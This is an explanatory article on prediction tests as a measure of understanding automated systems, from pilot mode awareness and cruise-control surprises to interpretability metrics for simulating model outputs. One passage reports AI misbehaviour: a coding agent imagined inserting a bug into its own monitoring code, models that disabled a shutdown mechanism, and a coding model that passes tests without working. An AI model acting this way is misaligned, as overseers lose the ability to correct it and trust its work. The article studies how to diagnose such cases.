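# Predicting what a machine will do as a measure of understanding AI

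## What a prediction test measures and why a prediction can fail

A prediction test measures how well someone understands an automated system. The tester describes a situation, asks what the system will do, and compares the answer with what the system does. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, give these tests to pilots and drivers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs, test people who have just read an explanation of a model to find out whether the explanation taught them anything.

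In aviation, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami summarized the questions that pilots on highly automated flight decks asked most often: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, cited his summary and added the question of how the crew had got into that mode. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, had reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews liked the new aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload and errors.

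Of these questions, "What will it do next?" makes the best test because people can soon check the answer. If a pilot says that the autopilot will level the aircraft off at 10,000 feet, everyone in the cockpit will know within minutes whether she was right. If she explains why it is climbing, nobody there can check her explanation on the spot, however fluent it is.

### Mental models, modes and two kinds of simulation

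An *overseer* is a person who supervises an automated system and may have to intervene; pilots and drivers are usually called *operators*. An overseer predicts what the system will do from a *mental model*, an internal account of how the system works. Someone who turns the thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster has a mental model of the thermostat as a tap. Most thermostats work as switches, so the room warms at the same rate and then gets too hot. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe how a pilot builds a mental model from displays, manuals and training, all of which leave out much of the machine. They add that the model decays without practice.

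A *mode* is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. Caps Lock, for example, makes the same key type a capital letter instead of a lowercase one. Cockpits have many more modes, and some are easy to confuse. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle on one display, where a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. The autopilot can also change mode without any command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Sarter and Woods therefore define mode awareness as the ability to track *and to anticipate* what the automation does.

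An *automation surprise* occurs when an aircraft's automation does something its operator did not expect. In effect, the operator has failed an unplanned prediction test. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces these events to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it is doing or about to do. Crews usually discover the gap from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flies through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, and seldom from the displays.

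In interpretability research, *simulatability* is the degree to which an observer can correctly predict a model's outputs, and the *simulator* is the person or other AI model that makes the predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tasks. In *forward simulation*, the simulator sees an input and predicts the output, such as whether a spam filter will let through an email you are about to send. In *counterfactual simulation*, the simulator sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, the simulator sees that the filter sent a newsletter to the junk folder, then predicts whether it would have done so without the word "free" in the subject line.

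The counterfactual task comes closer to testing whether the simulator understands why the model gave its answer, because the simulator has to judge which features of the original made the difference. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a typical procedure for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The simulator gets a question, the model's answer and a changed question about the same background text, and predicts the model's new answer. It then repeats the prediction with the model's explanation of its first answer. Any improvement is attributed to the explanation.

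### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a bank's model approves 90% of loan applications. An overseer who always predicts "approve" would score 90% without knowing anything about how the model decides.

Raw accuracy can also hide real knowledge. Suppose a colleague has worked out roughly which applicants the model rejects. Out of 100 applications, she spots 8 of the 10 rejections but wrongly predicts rejection for 12 applicants the model approves. She gets 86 right, four fewer than the person who knows nothing. On a sample split evenly between approvals and rejections, with the same error rates, she would score about 83% and he would score 50%.

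What counts, then, is the gain over a *baseline*, the accuracy that the simulator reaches without the explanation or knowledge under test:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A simulator can predict many of a model's outputs without understanding the model. The simplest way is to always give the same answer, and another is to give the correct answer to the task. One of the models that Hase and Bansal used classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time, so a careful reader who knew nothing about the model could have predicted its output about 81% of the time. They ruled out both shortcuts by balancing the test, with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs and of positive and negative ones. In the forward task, they also kept the explained examples separate from the test items, because some explanations reveal the model's output.

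Even on balanced data, their participants averaged about 63% on text and 71% on tables of personal data before they saw any explanations. If a study reported only a final score of 71% on the tables, an explanation that didn't help at all would look useful.

The baseline also has to come from the same simulator, since a stronger one predicts more without help. This is easy to arrange when the simulator is an AI model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the simulator a transcript of the model's behavior, first alone and then with the model's explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one simulator with explanations and another without, then subtracts one score from the other. It is harder to arrange with people. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants saw the same sixteen examples again, now with explanations, before predicting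 again, and the second look might have helped a little by itself.

A gain of five points also means different things at different baselines. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the most that the simulator could have gained:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the normalized gain is 0.5, because the explanation removed half of the remaining errors. A rise from 50% to 55% gives a gain of only 0.1. A gain of zero means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means that it misled. The measure is noisier when the baseline is high. With 100 test cases and a baseline of 90%, one extra correct answer raises the normalized gain by 0.1, five times as much as it would at a baseline of 50%.

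### Four causes of a wrong prediction

A score shows how often the predictor was wrong, but not why. One cause is a wrong belief about the system's rules, as in the thermostat example. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pilots with such a belief entered a new target for the flight path but activated no mode that would pursue it. A human colleague would have understood what they wanted, but the aircraft did not respond, which surprised them.

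An overseer can also know the rules but miss a change of state. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds speed by pitching the aircraft down. The mode ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. Pilots could enter it in at least three ways, including by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot did that, apparently without realizing how close to the target he was. The crew discovered that the aircraft was in open descent ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

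A prediction can also fail because the predictor doesn't know what information the system is receiving or what it assumes. On Lion Air flight 610, the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, a faulty sensor on the left side sent false readings to the flight-control program MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down. Someone who knew every rule in MCAS but trusted the sensor would not have predicted this. Mayne and colleagues give a milder example with a language model, taken from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. The model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the same model would agree that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, someone who understands the rule "compare the weights" still has to know how much the model assumes a dollar bill weighs.

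A prediction can also fail because the model's output is random. A language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. If a model approves an application in eight runs out of ten, the best possible prediction is "approve", and it will be wrong a fifth of the time however well the overseer understands the model. The normalized gain does not account for this limit, because its denominator is calculated as if 100% accuracy were attainable. Mayne and colleagues collected one output per input, so any run-to-run variation in their models counts as simulator error in their figures.

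Much apparent randomness comes from not knowing what state the system is in, though. Barshi and colleagues show this with the control column of the 737 MAX. If the autopilot is wrongly trimming the nose down, pulling the column back stops it, but this does not work if MCAS is doing the trimming. To a pilot who cannot tell which one is active, the control seems to work only sometimes, even though the system is completely predictable to its designer.

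The last cause is a wrong belief about the machine's objective. Suppose a viewer assumes that a video site recommends what he will enjoy most, when it selects what will keep him watching longest. He may know exactly what data the site holds on him and how it ranks videos. His predictions will still be right on most evenings, because the two objectives usually lead to the same video, but they will fail when the objectives lead to different ones.

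### Which part of the model was wrong

Two terms cover every cause on this list except pure chance. A *model mismatch* is a wrong prediction caused by the overseer's error about the system's rules, current state or inputs. *Goal-directed divergence* is unexpected behavior that occurs because the system pursues a different objective from the one the overseer assumed.

These two kinds of failure overlap, because an overseer who is wrong about the system's objective also has a wrong mental model. In the broad sense, then, every goal-directed divergence is also an error in the overseer's model. It still matters which part of the mental model was wrong, because the repairs differ. Better displays or training for the overseer can correct a false belief about the system's modes, but if the system is pursuing a different objective, informing the overseer doesn't change that objective.

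Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, imagine an AI company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. This looks like proof that the agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly works toward an aim of its own. But language models often do odd things, and the agent may have made a mistake or misread its task. Both cases call for a response, but the right fixes are very different. In the terms above, an agent that misread its task is a case of model mismatch, because its overseers were right about its objective but wrong about how it would read its instructions.

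*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the behavior disappeared when the investigators told the models plainly that the shutdown instruction took priority.

A system can show goal-directed divergence without knowing that it is acting against what its users want. For example, an overseer may assume that a coding model aims to write working software when training has taught it to aim at passing the tests. The model then writes code that passes the tests and does nothing else. The overseer could learn to predict this behavior every time and still be unable to say whether the model knew that its users wanted more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raises the same issue about models that comply with harmful requests, asking whether the model failed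 to recognize the harm or recognized it and went ahead.

Researchers disagree about how useful prediction is. Human-factors researchers such as Woods and Sarter hold that operators must be able to anticipate automation to supervise it safely. Mayne and colleagues apply this idea to AI and hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. Skeptics reply that a person or a machine can predict correctly from surface patterns without understanding anything. Others hold that the best way to predict a capable system is to attribute beliefs and goals to it and assume that it acts on them, which philosophers call the intentional stance. *Model Incrimination* argues that behavior alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned, since confusion can produce the same act, and that investigators therefore have to work out the cause case by case.

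## The case from aviation that operators must be able to anticipate automation

Pilots of older aircraft moved the controls and watched the result, but on modern airliners a computer called the flight management system (FMS) can fly most of the route while the pilots supervise it. Sarter and Woods argue that a supervising pilot needs to know what each mode makes the aircraft do and to stay "ahead of the FMS", meaning that she should know what the system will do before it does it.

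Their main reason is that the FMS can change modes without a command, so a pilot can't keep track of it by remembering which button she pressed last. Suppose she sets a rate of climb so high that the aircraft would lose too much speed. The FMS will abandon that rate and switch to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe. If she expected the switch, she knows at once that she asked for too much; otherwise she won't know why the aircraft is climbing more slowly than she told it to.

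Anticipation also gives the crew time. Woods and Sarter point out that a crew that learns of a problem only when the aircraft does something odd may have too little time left to fix it. They find that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew's mental model has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next. Designers can improve the displays before the next flight, but during a flight the pilot's main protection is her own expectation of what the automation will do.

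A pilot also most needs to anticipate the automation when she is busiest. In an unusual or hurried situation, the crew has more to monitor and discuss, and this is also when an awkward computer interface takes up the most attention. A pilot who already knows what the automation will do has one less thing to work out.

Ordinary flying does not reveal which pilots have this knowledge. The FMS offers at least five ways of changing altitude, and a pilot who understands two of them can fly for years without needing the others. If he is wrong about one of the others, he may never encounter the situation that would correct him, or the displays may be too uninformative for him to notice his mistake. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they teach a set of basic modes and leave pilots to learn the rest on the job. Finding the gaps requires putting pilots in the unusual situations and asking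 them what they expect.

### The Boeing 737 simulator study

Sarter and Woods did this with 20 airline pilots. They had surveyed pilots and watched training sessions to learn what pilots found difficult, and they worked with a flight instructor to design a flight that would bring out those difficulties. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the Boeing 737-300 in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours of experience in computerized cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on the aircraft and had no such experience.

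Each pilot flew a simulated 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer that did not move. An instructor in the other seat acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures and recorded the pilot's actions on a sheet listing the ways the flight could unfold. The experimenters asked most of their questions during quiet phases, without stopping the simulation. For example, when the aircraft was about to level off, they asked which mode indications the pilot expected to see.

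Fewer than six of the 20 pilots (30%) had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach.

One of these routine tasks also shows how competent pilots can work around a gap in their knowledge of the automation. The controller asked the pilots to join and follow a line leading outward from a radio beacon at Los Angeles. The FMS flies only toward waypoints, so a pilot who wants to use its navigation mode must first create one farther out on the line. All six trainees and half of the 14 experienced pilots had difficulty doing the task this way. But 13 of the 14 experienced pilots preferred another mode, which doesn't need the extra waypoint and is quicker at low altitude. On a normal flight they would have used that mode and done the task correctly, and nobody would have noticed that half the group had difficulty with the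 navigation mode.

#### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how he would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, switched on. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, sets out why the answer depends on speed.

Early in the takeoff roll, the autothrottle is in a mode called N1, after the measure of engine speed it controls. It moves the levers forward until the engines reach takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the levers back to idle in this mode, the autothrottle stays engaged and moves them forward again when he lets go. He therefore has to switch the autothrottle off before he pulls them back.

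At 64 knots the autothrottle switches to THR HOLD ("throttle hold") mode and stops moving the levers. From then on, the pilot only has to pull them back to idle, because doing so disengages the autothrottle.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots described the procedure as pulling the levers back, reversing the thrust and braking. At 40 knots this leaves the autothrottle on and still set to bring the engines to takeoff thrust. When the experimenters asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realized that they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Only four pilots had disconnected it straight away, and one of them thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if he left it out.

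Sarter and Woods conclude that 13 of the pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Three more knew the facts but didn't apply them, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Such a pilot could pass a written exam on the autothrottle and still give the wrong answer on the runway.

Their training helps explain their mistake. According to Javaux, pilots usually practice aborted takeoffs at high speed, close to the point where it is too late to stop. The simple procedure works there, so the sixteen pilots gave the answer that was right for the case they had practiced. At low speed, they needed to check the speed first and then add an action, and they had little chance to learn either step.

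High-speed aborts are also more dangerous, because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. At 40 knots there is normally plenty of runway left, so a brief struggle with the levers would probably do little harm. The result is therefore better evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in their knowledge of the automation than that this particular gap causes accidents.

#### What the pilots expected to see

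The cockpit display shows which of the two autothrottle modes, N1 or THR HOLD, is on. Five of the 20 pilots expected to see both modes during the takeoff roll, twelve named only one, and three could not predict any indication. Only one pilot predicted the entire sequence of mode indications for the takeoff.

The pilots did no better on the go-around mode, which they would use to abandon a landing and climb away. Five knew that it becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Eight knew that it depended on altitude but couldn't remember the figure, three thought it became available when the aircraft locked on to the radio beam that guides it down to the runway, and four had no idea.

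Once the aircraft has locked on to that beam, the approach mode is hard to turn off. The experimenters asked the pilots what they would do if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. Seven didn't know any way to leave the mode. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button a second time would turn the mode off. Sarter and Woods note that a pilot who had to avoid a collision would have no time to try methods until one worked.

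A thousand hours of experience had made the pilots better at operating the system but had left most of the gaps in place. The two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. These were the outbound line from the beacon, the question about climbing too steeply, which all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got wrong, and programming a descent partway through the cruise, which five of the six trainees and none of the experienced pilots failed. The experienced pilots were also much less likely to set a new target and forget to turn on the mode needed to reach it.

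The pilots may not have known about these gaps either. They had more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had led Sarter and Woods to expect. Some said afterward that they had never thought about the situation they were asked about. One comment was "I never knew that I did not know this." If that is common, an airline can't find the gaps by asking its pilots how well they understand the FMS.

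The study was small, with volunteers who flew one type of aircraft. Sarter and Woods did not record video because they judged that cameras would discourage pilots from taking part. The results therefore rest on notes the observer took during the flight, and nobody can score the sessions again.

### Whether asking changes the answer

A pilot asked "How would you abort at 40 knots?" may consider the autothrottle, which she might not do if a warning light came on during a real takeoff. Such prompting can't explain the low scores, since a hint should raise them. Even after a direct question about the autothrottle, only three of the 16 pilots corrected themselves. But a good score doesn't show that a pilot would think of the right answer unprompted.

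A more serious problem with the study is that it tested recall. A pilot asked to list the mode labels for a takeoff might forget several and still know what each one means when it appears, much as a driver might with the warning lights on his dashboard. The figure of five pilots out of 20 probably understates how many would have understood the labels on sight.

Sarter and Woods asked their questions in flight partly so that pilots would have to apply what they knew instead of reciting it. They also saw pilots make mistakes that no question had prompted. Eight of the 20 pilots turned on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start to descend. When the guidance beam failed during the final descent, its indications vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking straight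 at the display.

The aborted takeoff falls in between, because the pilots had to choose actions, which takes more than remembering a label, but they only described those actions. A pilot who actually pulled the levers back might feel them push against his hand and work out what was wrong. The two pilots who said they would hold the levers back argued in the debriefing that holding them would have been enough. Sarter and Woods doubt that a pilot who didn't understand the autothrottle would realize he needed to do this. Settling the question would have required pilots to carry out the abort in the simulator.

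Driving research offers some evidence that this kind of knowledge affects what people do. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* describes a simulator experiment by Gaspar and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When the system failed to detect an object in front, drivers with a strong mental model of the system responded faster than drivers with a weak one. Dickie and Boyle found that drivers who didn't know the system's limits were more willing to use it in conditions it could not handle. Those drivers may also be less careful in general, so the second finding is weaker evidence that their lack of knowledge was the cause.

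### Not knowing and not looking

When a pilot fails to anticipate a mode change, it is hard to tell from questions alone whether he didn't know the rule or was looking elsewhere. A pilot who didn't know the rule needs to learn how the system works, while one who was looking elsewhere needs better monitoring habits or a display that is harder to miss.

Sarter, Randy Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens studied this problem on the Boeing 747-400 (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulator trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device recorded where they looked. After the flight, they took a test of their mental model of the automation.

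During the flight, the experimenters artificially changed some of the mode indications and waited to see whether the pilot would notice. They asked the pilot no questions, which could have hinted at the changes.

Suppose the experimenters display a false mode label and the pilot doesn't react. If he never looked at the label, he can't have read it. If he looked at it but later couldn't explain what it should have shown, he probably lacked the knowledge. If he looked at it and could explain this later, he had the knowledge but didn't use it, like the three pilots in the earlier study who knew how the autothrottle worked.

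The separation between knowledge and scanning isn't perfect, because people look where they expect something to happen. A pilot who doesn't know that a mode change is due has little reason to check for one. Mumaw therefore treats knowledge of the system as part of monitoring. The test after the flight also helps here. If a pilot can explain when the mode should change but didn't look at that moment, his scanning was at fault.

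The team found that pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of what the automation was set up to do. They often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the aircraft, partly because they did not fully understand the modes.

A record of eye movements is also limited because a person can look at a label without taking it in. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data* (2023) discusses a set of airline safety events in which the crew lost track of what the aircraft was doing. In every event, the crew's attention had first moved away from the flight path, sometimes because they had decided to do paperwork. But the analysts also found contributing factors unrelated to attention, which an eye tracker would not have detected.

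More advanced automation did not solve the problem. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested pilots in a full simulation of the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. Pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. There also seemed to be more chances for pilots to step in too late, or not at all, when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest this may be because the A320's automation does more on its own and its parts are more closely linked. They regard poor mode awareness as a failure of coordination between pilot and machine, for which the pilot is only partly responsible.

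### Comparing two state diagrams

If the machine is part of the cause, an analyst should be able to find some of the problems before anyone flies or drives it. One way is to draw two diagrams. The first shows the states the machine can be in and the events that move it from one to another, and the second shows what the user believes about those states and events. The analyst starts both in matching states, applies the same events to each and looks for a point where their next states don't match.

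In symbols, let *m* be the machine's current state, *u* the state the user thinks it is in, and *e* an event. *M* and *U* are the rules for the next state in each diagram. There is a mismatch if

view(*M*(*m*, *e*)) ≠ *U*(*u*, *e*)

where "view" translates the machine's states into the terms the user thinks in. The translation matters because a user's model can be simpler than the machine without being wrong. A driver doesn't need to know whether the cruise control is opening or closing the throttle at a given moment, as long as he knows that it is holding 40 miles per hour.

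*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyzes an incident in which cruise control surprised Degani himself. He was driving on a highway in slow traffic on a rainy night, and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. The ramp went downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection, and he planned to slow down by taking his foot off the accelerator. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car jolted forward. He lost control of the car as it entered the intersection, which was empty at the time.

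Andre and Degani divide the cruise control system into five levels. At level 1 it is off. At level 2 it is on, but the driver has not set a speed. At level 3 it has a speed in memory, but the driver has pressed the brake and controls the car manually. At level 4 it is engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the accelerator. At level 5 it controls the speed. The table compares these levels with what Degani believed.

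| Event | What the machine does | What the driver believes |
|---|---|---|
| He turns the cruise control on | Level 2: waits for a speed | The same |
| He sets it to 40 mph | Level 5: holds 40 | The same |
| He accelerates to 60 and drives ten miles | Level 4: stays engaged while he overrides it | At first the same, but later that he alone controls the speed |
| He lifts his foot at the exit | Level 4: lets the car slow down | The car will slow down |
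| The speed drops to 40 | Level 5: holds 40 | The car will keep slowing down |

His belief was already wrong on the highway, but it led to no wrong predictions for several miles. When he lifted his foot, the car slowed as he expected. The predictions from the two diagrams differed only when the speed reached 40. A passenger could have exposed the error earlier by asking him what the car would do at that speed, though the question might also have reminded him that the cruise control was on.

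Andre and Degani also show that knowing the rules would not have been enough, because the driver had to know which state the machine was in. In Degani's car the controls looked the same at level 2 and level 4, but the car would continue to slow down below 40 only at level 2. Even a driver with a perfect model of the car could not have told from the controls alone whether it would keep slowing. Andre and Degani argue that the display should show the current state, so that the driver doesn't have to rely on memory.

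A wrong answer on a prediction test does not show that the person misunderstands the machine if the display lacks the information needed to answer. A light that showed when the cruise control was engaged would have helped Degani more than a lesson on how it worked.

Comparing diagrams has an advantage over questioning people, because an analyst can check every state and event, including combinations that no pilot has met. But the method needs a diagram of what the user believes. If the analyst bases that diagram on the manual or the training course, the comparison shows where a well-taught user would go wrong, but not what a particular user believes after forgetting some of the training.

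Javaux tries to predict from the machine itself which rules pilots will forget. He argues that they are most likely to forget rules with exceptions, especially when the exceptions are rare. On the 737, for example, a pilot normally holds an altitude by pressing one button. During an approach, that button does nothing until the pilot disconnects the autopilot, turns off two other guidance systems and re-engages the autopilot. Javaux reports that the gaps and errors his method predicted closely matched what observers saw in practice.

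### Drivers and partial automation

Car owners now face similar questions with much less training than pilots receive. Many new cars can steer themselves within a lane while the driver supervises, but manufacturers disagree about what should happen when the driver turns the wheel. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied what drivers expect. At the time of the study, lane centering stayed on while the driver steered within the lane in Ford and Nissan systems, but not in Tesla and General Motors systems. A driver who switches from a Ford to a Tesla may therefore wrongly predict that the car will keep helping him steer.

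The name of a system and the way people learn about it also affect what they expect it to do. Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, varied both and asked people about the system before and after they drove the car. Training that stressed what the system could do and played down its limits could make people overconfident, even when the technical information was accurate. Driving the car removed the differences in expectations about collision avoidance, but most other differences remained. This fits the results from the 737, where many gaps remained after experience in service.

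Better displays may not be enough either. For *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) watched people use driver-assistance systems with different interfaces, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them in depth. People confused the modes and made other errors with every interface, and the researchers traced many of the errors to the drivers' existing ideas about the system. Andre and Degani's indicator light would help a driver who has forgotten that the cruise control is on, but a driver who misunderstands what "on" means can read the light correctly and still wrongly predict what the car will do.

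In nearly all of these studies, the tester could look up the right answer because engineers had decided how the automation would behave and written it down. For example, the autothrottle changes mode at 64 knots, and the go-around mode becomes available below 2,000 feet. The tester could therefore grade an answer without flying the aircraft, even for a situation that had never occurred.

Learned driving software doesn't come with a manual that explains how it will behave. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a test of a self-driving car on a private track. Whenever the car surprised the safety driver, the researchers recorded what he thought it would have done in a different situation, both before and after he saw an explanation of its behavior. With no manual to check his answers against, they concentrated on explanations involving other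 road users, because they could easily change those situations and see what the car did.

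## The case from interpretability that predicting outputs tests an explanation

Anyone who can run a learned model can test a prediction about what it will do, even though nobody writes a manual explaining how such a model works.

Predicting outputs is a valuable test because researchers can't look up the true reason for a neural network's output and check an explanation against it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) complain that inventors of new explanation methods often just looked at a few examples and checked that the highlighted words matched their own intuitions.

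A reader's intuitions come from knowing the task, though, and the model may do the task in a strange way. Suppose a model that screens job applicants rejects everyone from certain zip codes. Lack of experience will seem a more sensible explanation for rejecting one of these applicants than the zip code. One way to test the two explanations is to give the applicant ten more years of experience and keep the zip code the same. A reader who believes the experience explanation will predict that the model now accepts the applicant, but the model will reject him again, as a reader who believes the zip code explanation would predict.

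In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests like this for judging an explanation when researchers have no particular use for it in mind. They described both forward and counterfactual simulation, but their counterfactual task was harder than the one most researchers use now. In their version, a person saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and had to work out what to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked people to predict the result, which is easier to do on a large scale.

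A prediction score also puts very different explanations on one scale. A tester can measure how much a list of weights, a similar past case or a paragraph of prose improves predictions of the same model. An explanation can fail this test even if everyone who reads it likes it.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that prediction tests will remain useful as models improve. In other tests of a model's explanations, researchers plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model reports using it, or they look for errors in its reasoning. Better models are misled by fewer hints and make fewer errors, so these tests have less to measure. A prediction test works even when the model makes no mistakes, because any good model has to change its answer when the relevant facts change, and a good explanation should help a reader predict when it will.

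### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models was the film-review classifier, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, using a table of personal data.

Participants predicted the same items twice, before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, the explanations covered the sixteen examples participants had studied. In the counterfactual test, the explanations covered the original version of each edited input. Besides balancing the data, the researchers made participants answer every item, so that nobody could raise their score by skipping inputs an explanation didn't cover.

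The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw each kind of explanation. The columns group the same predictions in two ways, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Method | What it shows | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A few features, each with a weight for or against the output | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
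| Anchor | A condition that makes the output very likely | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar stored case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that flips the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on tables and Prototype in the counterfactual test were statistically significant, and even those estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points. With twenty comparisons, we would also expect about one significant result by chance if none of the methods worked. The experiment is stronger evidence that most of these explanations helped little than that any particular one helped a lot.

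An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict an output, as with one of the film reviews. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's condition no longer applied, so even a participant who understood it perfectly had no basis for a prediction. The model rated the edited review as negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing explanations, and no method made predictions more accurate than before.

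Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" If people can tell which explanations are useful, they should predict better after seeing the ones they rate highly. Hase and Bansal found no evidence of this. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement in accuracy. The data can't rule out a weak link between ratings and usefulness, but a researcher who had collected only ratings would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

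Arora and colleagues gave people a better chance to learn. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether a model would label a hotel review as genuine or fake. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so participants couldn't do well by relying on their own judgment of the reviews. During training, they could edit each review and watch the model's output and the explanation change as they typed. They then predicted the model's outputs for new reviews, again before seeing any explanation.

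None of the explanations clearly improved participants' predictions, even for a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Participants who had seen the weights predicted that model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not.

But a second task showed that the participants had learned something. They had to edit a review to make the model less confident in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. Participants who had seen no explanations of a neural network called BERT got it to switch labels on 12% of the test reviews. The rate was 32% for participants who had seen highlighted words and lists of the words most typical of each label, which the researchers took from a simple model trained to imitate BERT.

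The two results are consistent if people learned which way certain words push the model but couldn't add up the effects of a hundred words in their heads. Someone who knows that "my family" makes the model more likely to call a review fake can delete the phrase, even if she can't predict the model's label for the whole review. So a gain of zero on a forward test doesn't prove that an explanation taught people nothing. The editing task is also close to the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed, so making that task easier to run may also have made it less sensitive.

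### Generality and precision

When a language model explains its output in a sentence, that sentence often applies to many other inputs too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured two properties of such explanations. *Generality* is the variety of inputs for which an explanation implies a prediction, and *precision* is how often those predictions are right.

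To compute them, take an explanation and write a set of changed inputs. Drop the ones for which the explanation implies no answer and call the rest *C*. For each remaining input *x′*, let *h*(*x′*) be the output that a reader infers from the explanation and *o*(*x′*) the model's actual output. Then

precision = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ 1[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)]

where |*C*| is the number of inputs in *C*, the sum runs over all of them, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For generality, let *α*(*x′*, *x″*) be the similarity of two inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

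generality = 1 − (1 / (|*C*|(|*C*| − 1))) × Σ *α*(*x′*, *x″*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different inputs, in both orders. In words, generality is one minus the average similarity.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Here are five changed questions with invented answers.

| Changed question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer | Result |
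|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Could a parrot reach a roof without climbing? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Can salmon fly? | None | No | Dropped |

Four questions remain, and the reader gets three of them right, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75.

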